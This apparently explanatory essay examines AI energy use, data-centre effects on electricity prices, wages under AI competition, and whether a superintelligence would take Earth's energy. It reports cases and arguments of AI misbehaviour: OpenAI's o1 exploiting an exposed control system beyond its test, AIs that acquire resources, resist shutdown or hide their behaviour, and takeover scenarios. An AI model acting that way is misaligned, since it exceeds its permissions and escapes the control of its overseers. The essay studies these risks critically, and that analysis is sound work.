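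A reversible computer would run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would apply only when the computer eventually erased the answer. A trillion steps that ended in a 12-bit answer could then, in principle, use little more energy than erasing 12 bits.

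Engineers are a long way from this. The British company Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River that uses reversible logic and recovers some of its electrical energy. In the company's own test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip on the same calculations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. A 30% saving is roughly equal to one year of ordinary progress in AI chips.

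Reversible chips also save the most energy when they run slowly, because sudden changes in voltage waste energy as heat. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's speed reduces its energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips could then do the work of one fast chip for half the power. If that rule held at much lower speeds, 10,000 chips running at a ten-thousandth of the speed would do the same work for a ten-thousandth of the power. Real transistors leak some current even when idle, which would end the savings well before that point. Running slowly also takes more chips, so an AI that could wait for results might run short of chips before it ran short of energy. The method suits only work that many chips can share. An AI that needed results quickly, or whose plans depended on long chains of reasoning, would still have to run its chips faster and use more energy.

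### Does efficiency reduce total demand?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England's total coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient, because the better engines made coal worth using in industries that had never used it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Whether it occurs depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Suppose computers become g times as efficient, the cost of a calculation falls in proportion, and users then run gᵉ times as many calculations. Total energy use changes by a factor of gᵉ⁻¹. With a tenfold gain in efficiency and e = 0.5, users run 3.2 times as many calculations and energy use falls by 68%. With e = 1.2, they run 16 times as many and energy use rises by 58%.

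Recent figures look more like the second case. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. This is partly because people have moved to tasks that use more energy. Ten billion text queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.7 TWh a year at a high estimate of one watt-hour each, which is less than 1% of what data centres use. Generating video, or having an agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

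Litowitz and colleagues argue that each tenfold fall in the cost of computation has increased the use of AI more than tenfold. Use did grow as costs fell, but the models also became much better at the same time and investors paid for a lot of capacity in advance, so cheaper computation can't account for all of the growth. Demand might respond less to falling costs once AI already does most of the work people want done.

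Competition could keep energy demand growing even if computation gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks, where cheaper computation leads both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. If each side doubles its search for flaws in the other's software, both use twice the energy and neither may be safer. Genewein and colleagues also expect that more advanced AIs might each need much more computation, which would offset some of the savings.

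### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. On Earth, this heat would become a problem well before computers used as much power as the planet receives from the sun.

A planet warms or cools until it gives off as much energy as it takes in. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight and absorbs the rest, an average of 238 W per square metre. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so to radiate 1% more, Earth would have to become about 0.25% warmer. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 K, so it would warm by about 0.6 K (0.6°C). Balbi and Lingam apply the same percentage to the average surface temperature of 288 K, which gives 0.7 K. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective ice, which would probably add to the warming.

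One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 1,200 TW, or 60 times present world energy use. Spread over the planet, that is 2.4 W per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 W that Balbi and Lingam cite for the greenhouse effect of human activity. Today's energy use adds only 0.04 W. The next table shows how much extra heat, calculated with their formula, would bring Earth to three further thresholds they discuss.

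| Possible result | Warming before feedbacks | Extra heat | Doublings from 55 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warming on the scale of today's greenhouse effect** | 0.7 K | 1,200 TW | 14.4 |
| **Collapse of biodiversity worldwide** | 6 K | 10,400 TW | 17.5 |
| **Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals** | 12 K | 21,500 TW | 18.6 |
| **Gradual loss of the oceans** | 42 K | 88,000 TW | 20.6 |

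If energy use doubled every year, it would go from the first row to the last in about six years. The oceans would take time to warm, so people might not feel the full effect of one doubling before the next began. Slow growth would eventually reach the same thresholds. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilisation whose energy use grew by 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

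The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, and add heat only by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel adds 0.3 W of heat for each watt of light it collects. If it turns a fifth of that light into electricity, it adds 1.5 W of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with about 3 W for a typical nuclear station. Solar power would therefore delay the problem by about one doubling of energy use.

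Waste heat from AI is negligible today. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn of a 6.5-year countdown to ecological collapse, which they calculate by dividing the heat needed to warm Earth another 0.3°C by the rate at which Earth is now gaining heat. But greenhouse gases cause most of that gain, as Zhu and Zhu accept, and data centres release less than 0.01% as much heat as Earth gains. Their carbon emissions are a more immediate concern, and cleaner power stations could remove those.

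A superintelligence could avoid heating Earth by moving its computers into space. They would need large radiators, because heat escapes slowly in a vacuum. A flat radiator at 300 K gives off about 460 W per square metre from each side, so a 1 GW data centre would need a radiator of about one square kilometre. Zhu and Zhu dismiss the idea because of the slow cooling, but a radiator of that size is not prohibitive. The main obstacle would be launching the material, and an AI that could make radiators from asteroids or lunar rock would not have to launch much. Heat therefore limits what a superintelligence can do on Earth without ruining it for people, but not what it can do elsewhere in the solar system.

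### Would the demand ever stop?

How much energy a superintelligence would try to use depends on its goals. Some goals need only a limited amount of computation. An AI that manages a power grid has to predict demand and respond to faults, and once it does both almost perfectly, another data centre would help it little. Most of the services that Drexler describes, each with a limited task, also need only limited computation. Curing every disease might take an enormous amount of computation, but the work would eventually end.

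Other goals have no natural end. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems or create as many happy digital minds as possible could use every extra joule. If it valued each mind equally, each additional gigawatt would be worth as much to it as the first.

Many goals lie between these extremes, because extra computation helps less and less. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of value each time it doubles its computing power, but gives up 0.01 units for each gigawatt it could have used for something else. If it grows from 64 to 128 GW, it gains 1 unit and gives up 0.64, so it should expand. If it doubled again to 256 GW, it would give up 1.28 units, more than it would gain. Its best size is about 144 GW. If energy were worth a tenth as much in other uses, its best size would be ten times larger. If the AI had no other use for the energy, diminishing returns alone would not limit its demand.

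A limited goal can also lead to unlimited demand for energy if the AI tries to be certain of success. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it may keep building sensors and computers to check. A designer could tell it to stop once it was 99.9% sure, but the AI would also have to accept the remaining risk.

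Takahashi argues that better predictions help with almost any goal, so autonomous agents will tend to acquire computers and sensors. He thinks whether a singleton forms could depend partly on whether designers can limit that tendency. A fixed energy budget is an obvious method, but an AI limited to 10 GW might build a second AI without a limit, so the budget would have to cover everything the AI caused to be built, which is much harder to define and check.

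An arms race would give even AIs with modest goals a reason to expand. A singleton, a single agent in control of the world, would have no rivals to keep up with, though it might still prepare for accidents or for threats from outside the solar system. If its goal were limited, it might therefore use less energy than several competing AIs with the same goal.

Merging AIs with different goals would not average out their demand for energy. If one AI wants a grid that works well and another wants as many computers as possible, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals will get the grid working well, then spend everything left on computers. What is left will also go to computers if the two stay separate and nobody restrains the second. Suppose 19 of 20 AIs are satisfied with 10 GW each, and the other starts at 10 GW and doubles its use every year. After ten years, the 19 use 190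 GW between them and the other uses 10,240 GW, about half of what the whole world uses now.

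## What happens when AIs and people buy from the same energy supply?

If no single AI or government controls the world, AI systems will mostly have to buy their energy, as everyone else does. People could then end up with less energy, without any attack or theft, because other buyers could afford to pay more. A mild version of this competition already exists, but between human buyers. People run the companies that own the data centres, and those companies buy electricity with money from customers and investors. The AI models own nothing and don't buy power for themselves.

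### Data centres and household bills

Average household electricity prices in the United States rose by roughly 20% between 2021 and 2024, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). Many people blame data centres, but economists disagree about whether they are responsible, because a large new customer can raise or lower prices. Extra demand makes grid operators turn on more expensive power stations, which raises the wholesale price of electricity. But household bills also cover wires, transformers and buildings, whose cost hardly changes with use, and a new customer takes on part of that cost, which can lower other customers' bills.

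Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and delivers 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh), with fuel costing 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). It has to charge 15 cents per kWh, 10 for the fixed costs and 5 for the fuel. A data centre then adds 200 GWh of demand and pushes the fuel cost up to 6 cents. The fixed costs are spread over more electricity and fall to 8.3 cents per kWh, so the price falls to 14.3 cents. But if the grid needs another $60 million a year of lines and power stations to serve the data centre, the price rises to 19.3 cents.

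In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that in the United States between 2015 and 2024, a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average household electricity rates by about 0.4%. Companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states could mislead. They therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state to help predict where companies later built data centres, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways. The plan should have little other connection with today's electricity prices once the analysis allows for population and economic output.

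The size of this effect is uncertain. Watten and colleagues found that it was about half as large from 2019 onwards, and they found no effect when they analysed year-to-year changes. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which is largely funded by electricity companies. But other researchers have also struggled to find a general increase. The Rutgers Bloustein School compared household bills across utilities and found no statistically significant effect. One estimate was an extra 35 cents a month, and another, which gave more weight to utilities with more households, was a saving of about $2. However, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) mentions a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

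Data centres have, however, raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average, according to *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It models nearly every conventional power station in the country and compares the lowest-cost way to meet each hour's demand with and without data centres. In the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or more than 10%. In Texas it was less than $1, probably because Texas has built so many new power stations. Wholesale buyers paid power station owners an extra $12.6 billion in profits between 2021 and 2025, but more than half of that arose in regions where regulated utilities should eventually pass it back to customers.

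These findings are compatible. Kay and colleagues hold the set of power stations fixed, so they capture the cost of running more expensive stations, but not the benefit of building new ones or sharing the cost of the wires. Watten and colleagues measure what households paid, which reflects all three effects. Together the studies suggest that data centres do little harm to households when supply can grow with demand, and more when it can't.

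Supply often can't grow quickly. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which followed counties from 2010 to 2024, identifies a "grid construction lag" three years after a county gets its first data centre. When the power lines into an area are full, congestion raises the local wholesale price. *Don't Blame the Data Centers* describes a University of Southern California study in which the first data centre at a point on the grid added $2.30 per MWh to this congestion cost within a year.

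The clearest harm so far is in the region served by PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in future years, and its customers pay for those promises. Data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the cost of three consecutive auctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports a later estimate of $29.4 billion over four auctions. Both figures come from PJM's independent market monitor, and the later one includes data centres that companies have forecast but not yet built. Over the first part of 2026, the charge was $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the wholesale price. If a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month paid all of that, its bill would be about $10 higher.

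PJM forecasts that peak summer demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites this forecast and adds that obstacles outside the market are slowing the construction of new supply.

A shortage can raise electricity prices sharply because households can't easily cut their use at short notice. Watten and colleagues cite research in which a 10% price rise reduces use by only about 1% in the short run. If that relationship held for larger changes and supply stayed fixed, the price would have to rise by about 67% for data centres to take 5% of the electricity households had been using, and nearly triple for them to take 10%. A data centre whose chips cost far more than its electricity may hardly reduce its use in response to such an increase.

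Forecasts therefore depend heavily on what gets built. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres could raise American wholesale prices by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50% if companies build everything they have proposed and run it constantly. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 data centres announced for Texas, with a total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In their main example, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh during the May to October peak season, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and new transmission lines for the rest.

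These results depend heavily on location. Without new infrastructure, 5 GW of extra demand in Houston would leave 34.5 GWh unmet over a season, while the same demand in Childress, a small town in the north of the state, would leave 18,700 GWh unmet. If companies could build gas power stations next to the data centres, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the increase for households would fall from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. The increase also varies with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five years they used.

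### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited the industry's use of power and water. Large customers had asked to connect 474 GW of demand, about 90% of it for data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The state's highest recorded demand is 91 GW (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

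Companies probably won't build all 474 GW. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* describes a large share of the requests as speculative, and argues that these speculative requests distort planning and push costs onto other customers. The audit covers who owns each project, how the project will pay for itself and whether it will bring its own power and water, which could help regulators separate serious projects from the rest. But the order didn't specify what a project must do to pass.

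FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the state's environmental regulator resumed its review of permits in November, after receiving notice that the audit was complete. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that on 3 December the grid operator, ERCOT, still planned to finish the audit by 10 December. 95% of the projects had already replied to the survey, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January.

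Willingness to pay doesn't always decide who gets electricity. In Texas, the companies behind these projects had money to spend, but a governor facing re-election could still make them wait.

### Memory chips

Households are also competing with data centres for memory chips, and here they are losing. AI data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026, according to projections in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. The three companies that make about 90% of DRAM have moved production towards the specialised memory that AI chips need, which is made in the same factories and brings in more money.

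Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, and that one version of Microsoft's Xbox games console costs 33% more. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) describes research showing that phone prices have risen by an average of 15% worldwide, and by more in the markets where people can least afford them. Production capacity for DRAM should grow by about 50% by 2028, but the shortage will probably last at least until then.

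The memory shortage is a useful example because nobody set out to deprive phone buyers. The chips went to the customers who could pay most, and the poorest buyers gave up the most. The comparison is limited, since people can postpone buying a phone but not eating.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Today's data centres serve people, so much of the money they spend on electricity comes back to people as services, wages or profits. That would change if AIs could do every job better and more cheaply. Economists often answer this worry with David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage, which shows that someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade.

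Suppose an AI can complete either 100 research tasks or 50 care tasks in a day, and a person can complete either one research task or five care tasks. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two research tasks for each care task it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a research task. Both gain if they trade research tasks for care tasks one for one. The person can do five care tasks and receive five research tasks in return, instead of completing one alone, and the AI gives up one research task for each care task instead of two.

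Under Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, a person will always have something to sell, but may not earn enough from it to buy food. The theory also assumes a fixed number of workers on each side, whereas the owner of an AI can start another copy whenever there is a computer and enough energy to run it.

Suppose an AI can do a person's day of work on $2 of energy, and anyone can run as many of these AIs as they like for the cost of the energy. No employer will pay a person much more than $2 for the same work. If the person's food and shelter cost $20 a day, the wage covers only a tenth of that. The resources that keep one person alive could instead run ten AIs, so a buyer who cared only about getting work done would spend the money on AIs.

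A cost of $2 is plausible. At Sharma's figure of 10 kW for a brain's worth of computing, an eight-hour day would use 80 kWh, which costs $6.40 at 8 cents per kWh. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, that cost would fall below $2 in about four years. This estimate leaves out the price of the hardware and is only as reliable as the comparison with the brain.

Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some of the work, but tractors did it for less than the cost of the horses' feed. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that compete with them and vote for public support such as pensions.

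### Could scarcity keep wages up?

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid work even if AIs were better at everything. An AI needs a computer as well as energy, and while it does one job, that computer can't do another. Suppose a day's bookkeeping is worth $150 to a company. An AI could do it on $2 of energy, but the same computer could earn a profit of $500 by designing drugs. Counting that lost profit, bookkeeping by AI costs $502, so the company will hire a person.

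This protection depends on how much money the chips could bring in elsewhere. As manufacturers produce more chips, the additional ones go to less valuable jobs because the most valuable jobs already have enough. If the best alternative use of the chips brings in $30, AI bookkeeping costs $32, and the bookkeeper can't earn much more than that. If the alternative brings in $3, AI bookkeeping costs $5, and the bookkeeper can't earn much more than $5. The bookkeeper's wages no longer cover $20 of food and shelter once the alternative brings in less than $18.

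The memory shortage supports Smith's view that computing power is scarce, but it also shows how hard companies are working to end the scarcity. His argument is also weaker if AIs run short of energy rather than chips, because an energy shortage, unlike a chip shortage, also affects people's food supply. Smith recognised this danger and suggested that governments could limit AI's energy use so that enough remains for people.

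Such a reserve might limit AIs only slightly. Suppose they could eventually draw on 100 terawatts, and governments set aside 20, about what the whole world uses now. AIs that doubled their energy use every year would reach the remaining 80 terawatts only about four months before they would have reached the full 100. But the reserve would be hard to enforce, because AI companies could offer far more for that energy than households could.

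Matthew Barnett is less optimistic. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he argued that comparative advantage doesn't set a floor under wages, and that they could fall below what a person needs to live. When the number of workers grows much faster than the land, machines and other resources they work with, each extra worker adds less. A simple formula for an economy's output shows how this could happen:

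Y = A√(LR)

L is the amount of labour, including AIs, R is the amount of other resources, and A measures how good the technology is. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which here is ½A√(R/L). If AIs increase the supply of labour 100-fold while resources and technology stay the same, total output and the income from each unit of resources rise tenfold, but wages fall to a tenth of their former level.

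Better technology could prevent the fall, but A would have to increase tenfold to return wages to where they started. Wages also wouldn't fall if resources grew as fast as labour. Barnett accepts that technological progress could offset the fall for some time. He also points out that low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people can live on investments or government payments.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that extra machines needn't impoverish workers if the economy can produce more of everything that workers and machines need. But if something essential is in fixed supply, such as land or certain sources of energy, machines will compete with people for it and raise its price. They compare this to the economist Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning that population would outgrow the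 food supply, but with machines as the growing population.

Smith's argument is persuasive while the supply of chips is harder to expand than the supply of energy and land, as it is now, but Barnett's becomes more persuasive once companies can build chips and AIs faster than they can find places and power to run them. Some work might be an exception to both arguments. People may still pay to watch human athletes or to be cared for by a human nurse, however cheap the alternatives, but those customers would need an income from somewhere.

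### Why ownership matters more than wages

Higher energy prices would raise the wage a person could ask for, because an AI would cost more to run. They would also raise the price of food, since farms need land, fertiliser and fuel. In the table, an AI uses 20 kWh to do a day's work, electricity starts at 10 cents per kWh, and half of a person's $20 living costs rise in line with the price of energy. The owner is a person who also receives the income from 7.5 kW of constant electricity generation, initially worth $18 a day.

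| Price of energy | Daily wage | Daily living costs | Worker without property | Worker who owns 7.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 cents per kWh** | $2 | $20 | $18 short | Breaks even |
| **20 cents per kWh** | $4 | $30 | $26 short | $10 left over |
| **50 cents per kWh** | $10 | $60 | $50 short | $40 left over |

Both people do the same work for the same wage, but a fivefold price rise leaves one with a much larger shortfall and makes the other comfortable. When AIs set the price of labour, a person's standard of living depends mainly on what they own.

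*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates a general version of this result, the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to the theorem, a market can, under certain conditions, reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes what people own. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. That could describe a market in which AIs buy all the energy and people starve, or one in which people live well, and competition alone doesn't determine which occurs.

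Governments could use this to help people. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing the income from things in fixed supply, such as land, because the tax doesn't reduce the supply. A government could also buy shares in power stations and land, and pay the income to its citizens. Alaska has paid its residents from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. In recent years each resident has usually received between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is only about $3 to $5 a day. A fund that owned a large part of the energy supply of an AI economy might pay much more.

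Perrier argues that advanced AIs could undermine the conditions for the theorem. AIs can copy themselves, so if every agent were entitled to an equal share of energy, an AI could make a thousand copies and claim a thousand shares. A government would need a rule about who counts as an agent. AIs might also be able to change what people want. An AI that persuaded people to sell their land cheaply could leave them with nothing, even though every sale was voluntary. A rule that people can't sell their share of the fund would guard against this. Alaskans, for example, can't sell their future payments from the state's fund.

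### Would competition favour the AIs that take the most?

Even if people owned enough to begin with, competition could gradually change what AIs are like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can happen without genes or sex, as long as individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more successors than others. AIs could meet these conditions, since developers copy and modify successful models and abandon the rest. AIs that acquire resources and resist being shut down might then become common, even if nobody wanted them to.

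Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made a similar argument in interviews. He says that if several superintelligences compete, the one that controls the most computers can learn the most, which helps it gain more computers. An AI with only a slight tendency to acquire resources for itself could therefore come to dominate the others.

How quickly this would happen depends on the size of the advantage and the speed of growth. Suppose type A reinvests everything it earns and grows by 50% a year, while type B gives a tenth of its earnings to people and grows by 45%. If A starts with 1% of all AI resources, it would take about 135 years to catch up with B. If these were monthly growth rates, it would take about 11 years.

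People wouldn't necessarily become poorer during that time, because B's gifts would grow by 45% a year along with its earnings, even as B's share of the total shrank. But once the energy supply stopped growing, A could expand only by taking energy from B or from people, and B's gifts would shrink along with its resources.

A law could remove the advantage A gets from its lack of generosity. If every AI had to pay a tenth of its earnings to people, A would grow at 45% too. Laws against theft also change which traits succeed, because an AI that seized a rival's computers could lose its own. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, because a country that exempted its AIs would attract investment, and its AIs would grow faster than AIs elsewhere.

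Customers select AIs as well, much as people turned wolves into dogs by feeding and breeding the friendlier ones. A company whose AI ignored instructions or ran up unexplained electricity bills would probably lose business to one whose AI did neither. But customers can select only for what they notice, so they might favour AIs that hide their behaviour well. People's influence also depends on how much they spend. An AI company that makes 90% of its sales to people has to please them, but one that makes 98% of its sales to AI-run firms could lose every human customer and still keep almost all its revenue.

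People's influence as customers would therefore shrink with their incomes, though owning land and energy would help preserve it. Votes don't depend on income in the same way. A Texan who can barely pay an electricity bill has the same vote for governor as the owner of a data centre, and could keep it even if wages fell to $2 a day. But the vote would protect that person's energy supply only while the government could enforce its decisions on companies and AIs much richer than itself.

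## Would a singleton leave people the energy and land they need?

Under a singleton, people could not rely on prices or elections to protect their energy supply. If the single agency at the top were a superintelligent machine, it could take power stations, farmland and sunlight without paying for them. How much people kept would depend on how useful these resources were to the machine and how much it cared about people.

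### Why almost any goal needs energy

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He has also illustrated the point with a chess robot whose only goal is to win. The robot can't win if someone unplugs it, and it will usually play better with more computers, so it has a reason to stay switched on and acquire more computers, though nobody gave it either goal.

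Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more exactly and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about.

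Energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. An AI would need computers to calculate the digits of pi and laboratories to cure diseases. Even an AI whose goals involved only software would need chips, cooling and electricity. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares this to mining. People live on the surface and have no natural interest in what lies a hundred metres below it, but they dig enormous pits to get metal.

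Bostrom argues that a singleton would not stop gathering resources once it had enough energy to run itself, even though it would have nobody to impress or outdo, which is often why people accumulate wealth. More resources would let it think faster and for longer, build backups and strengthen its defences. It could collect them with little effort by building one space probe that makes copies of itself from the material it finds. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it and to work out better ways of running it.

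An impatient AI might still expand this way. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 100 units after 30 years. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year values that return at 5.7 units at launch, so launching is worthwhile, and would be equally worthwhile a million years later. At a discount of 20% a year, the return is worth only 0.4 units, so the AI would never launch the probe.

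Some goals give an AI little reason to expand. An AI that has to win one chess game by noon would gain nothing from a power station that takes a year to build. Another AI's final goal might rule out taking resources that people are using. Bostrom adds that an AI may lack the technology to expand easily, or may find that others have already claimed everything within reach.

Bostrom argues that even an AI whose goal has a clear end, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on using energy to check its work. But his argument applies only if the AI has no better use for the energy and gives up nothing it values by using it. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, further checks can add at most a millionth of the value of success. An AI that placed slightly more value than that on leaving people's energy alone would stop checking.

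### The sunlight argument

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to leave a gap for the light that now reaches the planet.

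Earth has a radius of about 6,371 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so its share of the Sun's output is

(6,371 / (2 × 150,000,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send $77 to anyone who asks. He will do so only if he wants to. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for people would do slightly better without the gap, so it would have no reason to leave one.

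Several readers objected to the comparison, pointing out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already have, which most humans regard as a much stronger claim than a request for a gift. These are good reasons to expect generosity from Arnault, but they apply to an AI only if it shares some of his values. Yudkowsky says he meant the comparison to show only that agents don't give up even small amounts for a goal that doesn't interest them.

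Read this way, the argument is sound, but it shows only that the size of the solar system doesn't protect people by itself. Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI would not care about people at all, and he accepts that if it did, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. All human bodies together run on about 800 GW, roughly one part in 216,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address the same question in the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The section *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares people's position to that of chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. People want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving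 up any territory they already have. An AI could similarly take both Earth and the rest of the solar system.

### Would an AI ever have enough?

The sunlight argument assumes that at least one powerful AI would want far more than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that a company such as OpenAI would regard an AI that escaped and used only one small solar panel as a failure, and would build a replacement.

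He also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to be persistent. His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This test and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are both good evidence of persistence within a task. The test is weaker evidence of unlimited demand for energy, because the model had nothing more to gain once it had the answer.

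According to the book's supplement, an AI with many different preferences would probably have at least one that it could never fully satisfy. Suppose an AI has 30 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being impossible to fully satisfy. The chance that at least one is impossible to fully satisfy is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An AI with such a preference would always have some use for more energy.

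An AI with a limitless goal can still act on its other preferences, just as someone who always wants more money still pays for food. If it prefers that people survive, it may set aside what they need and use everything else for the limitless goal. The outcome depends on how strong that preference is compared with how much the AI values the energy people would use.

Designers might try to make an AI lazy instead. According to *Can we just make it lazy?*, companies are unlikely to do this because customers don't want a lazy assistant. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that a lazy AI might build an AI that isn't lazy, just as a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant might do so to avoid ever working again. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict, based on past research but without proof, that a superintelligence able to modify itself would lose any laziness that training had added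 only superficially. Like a fixed energy budget, laziness would have to extend to whatever the AI caused to be built.

### Space has more energy, but Earth is closer

An AI could get far more energy in space than on Earth. Above the atmosphere, a panel that always faces the Sun receives 1,360 W per square metre, with no nights or clouds. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, 73,500 square kilometres of them (a square about 270 km on each side) would supply as much power as the world now uses.

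Catching as much sunlight as Earth does would take about 128 million square kilometres of collectors. At 10 grams per square metre, they would weigh 1.3 billion tonnes, about as much as a rocky asteroid one kilometre across. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun itself as an even larger prize, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

An AI couldn't use resources in space until it could reach them, and its first factories, mines and power stations would be on Earth. The book's supplement argues that people would probably die because they lived at "ground zero". The simplest way to reach other planets and stars would start with extracting Earth's resources, and an AI that didn't care about people might have no reason to choose a gentler method.

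In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might also burn plants and animals for fuel. He estimates from memory that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Even if that held for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would yield only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. The fuel might be useful in the first weeks of expansion but would soon be irrelevant.

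Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the side effects of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. About 1,200 TW of extra heat on Earth would cause about as much warming as today's human-caused greenhouse effect, and larger amounts would be disastrous. An AI could avoid the worst damage by limiting its industry on Earth and doing the rest in space, but it would expand more slowly at first.

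Keeping Earth habitable might delay an AI only briefly. Suppose it would prefer to build 19,200 TW of industry on Earth before moving into space, but limits itself to 1,200 TW to keep the planet habitable. It then starts in space with a sixteenth of the industry, four doublings behind. It will reach any later size four weeks late if its industry also doubles every week in space, or four years late if it doubles every year there.

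### How much concern would be enough?

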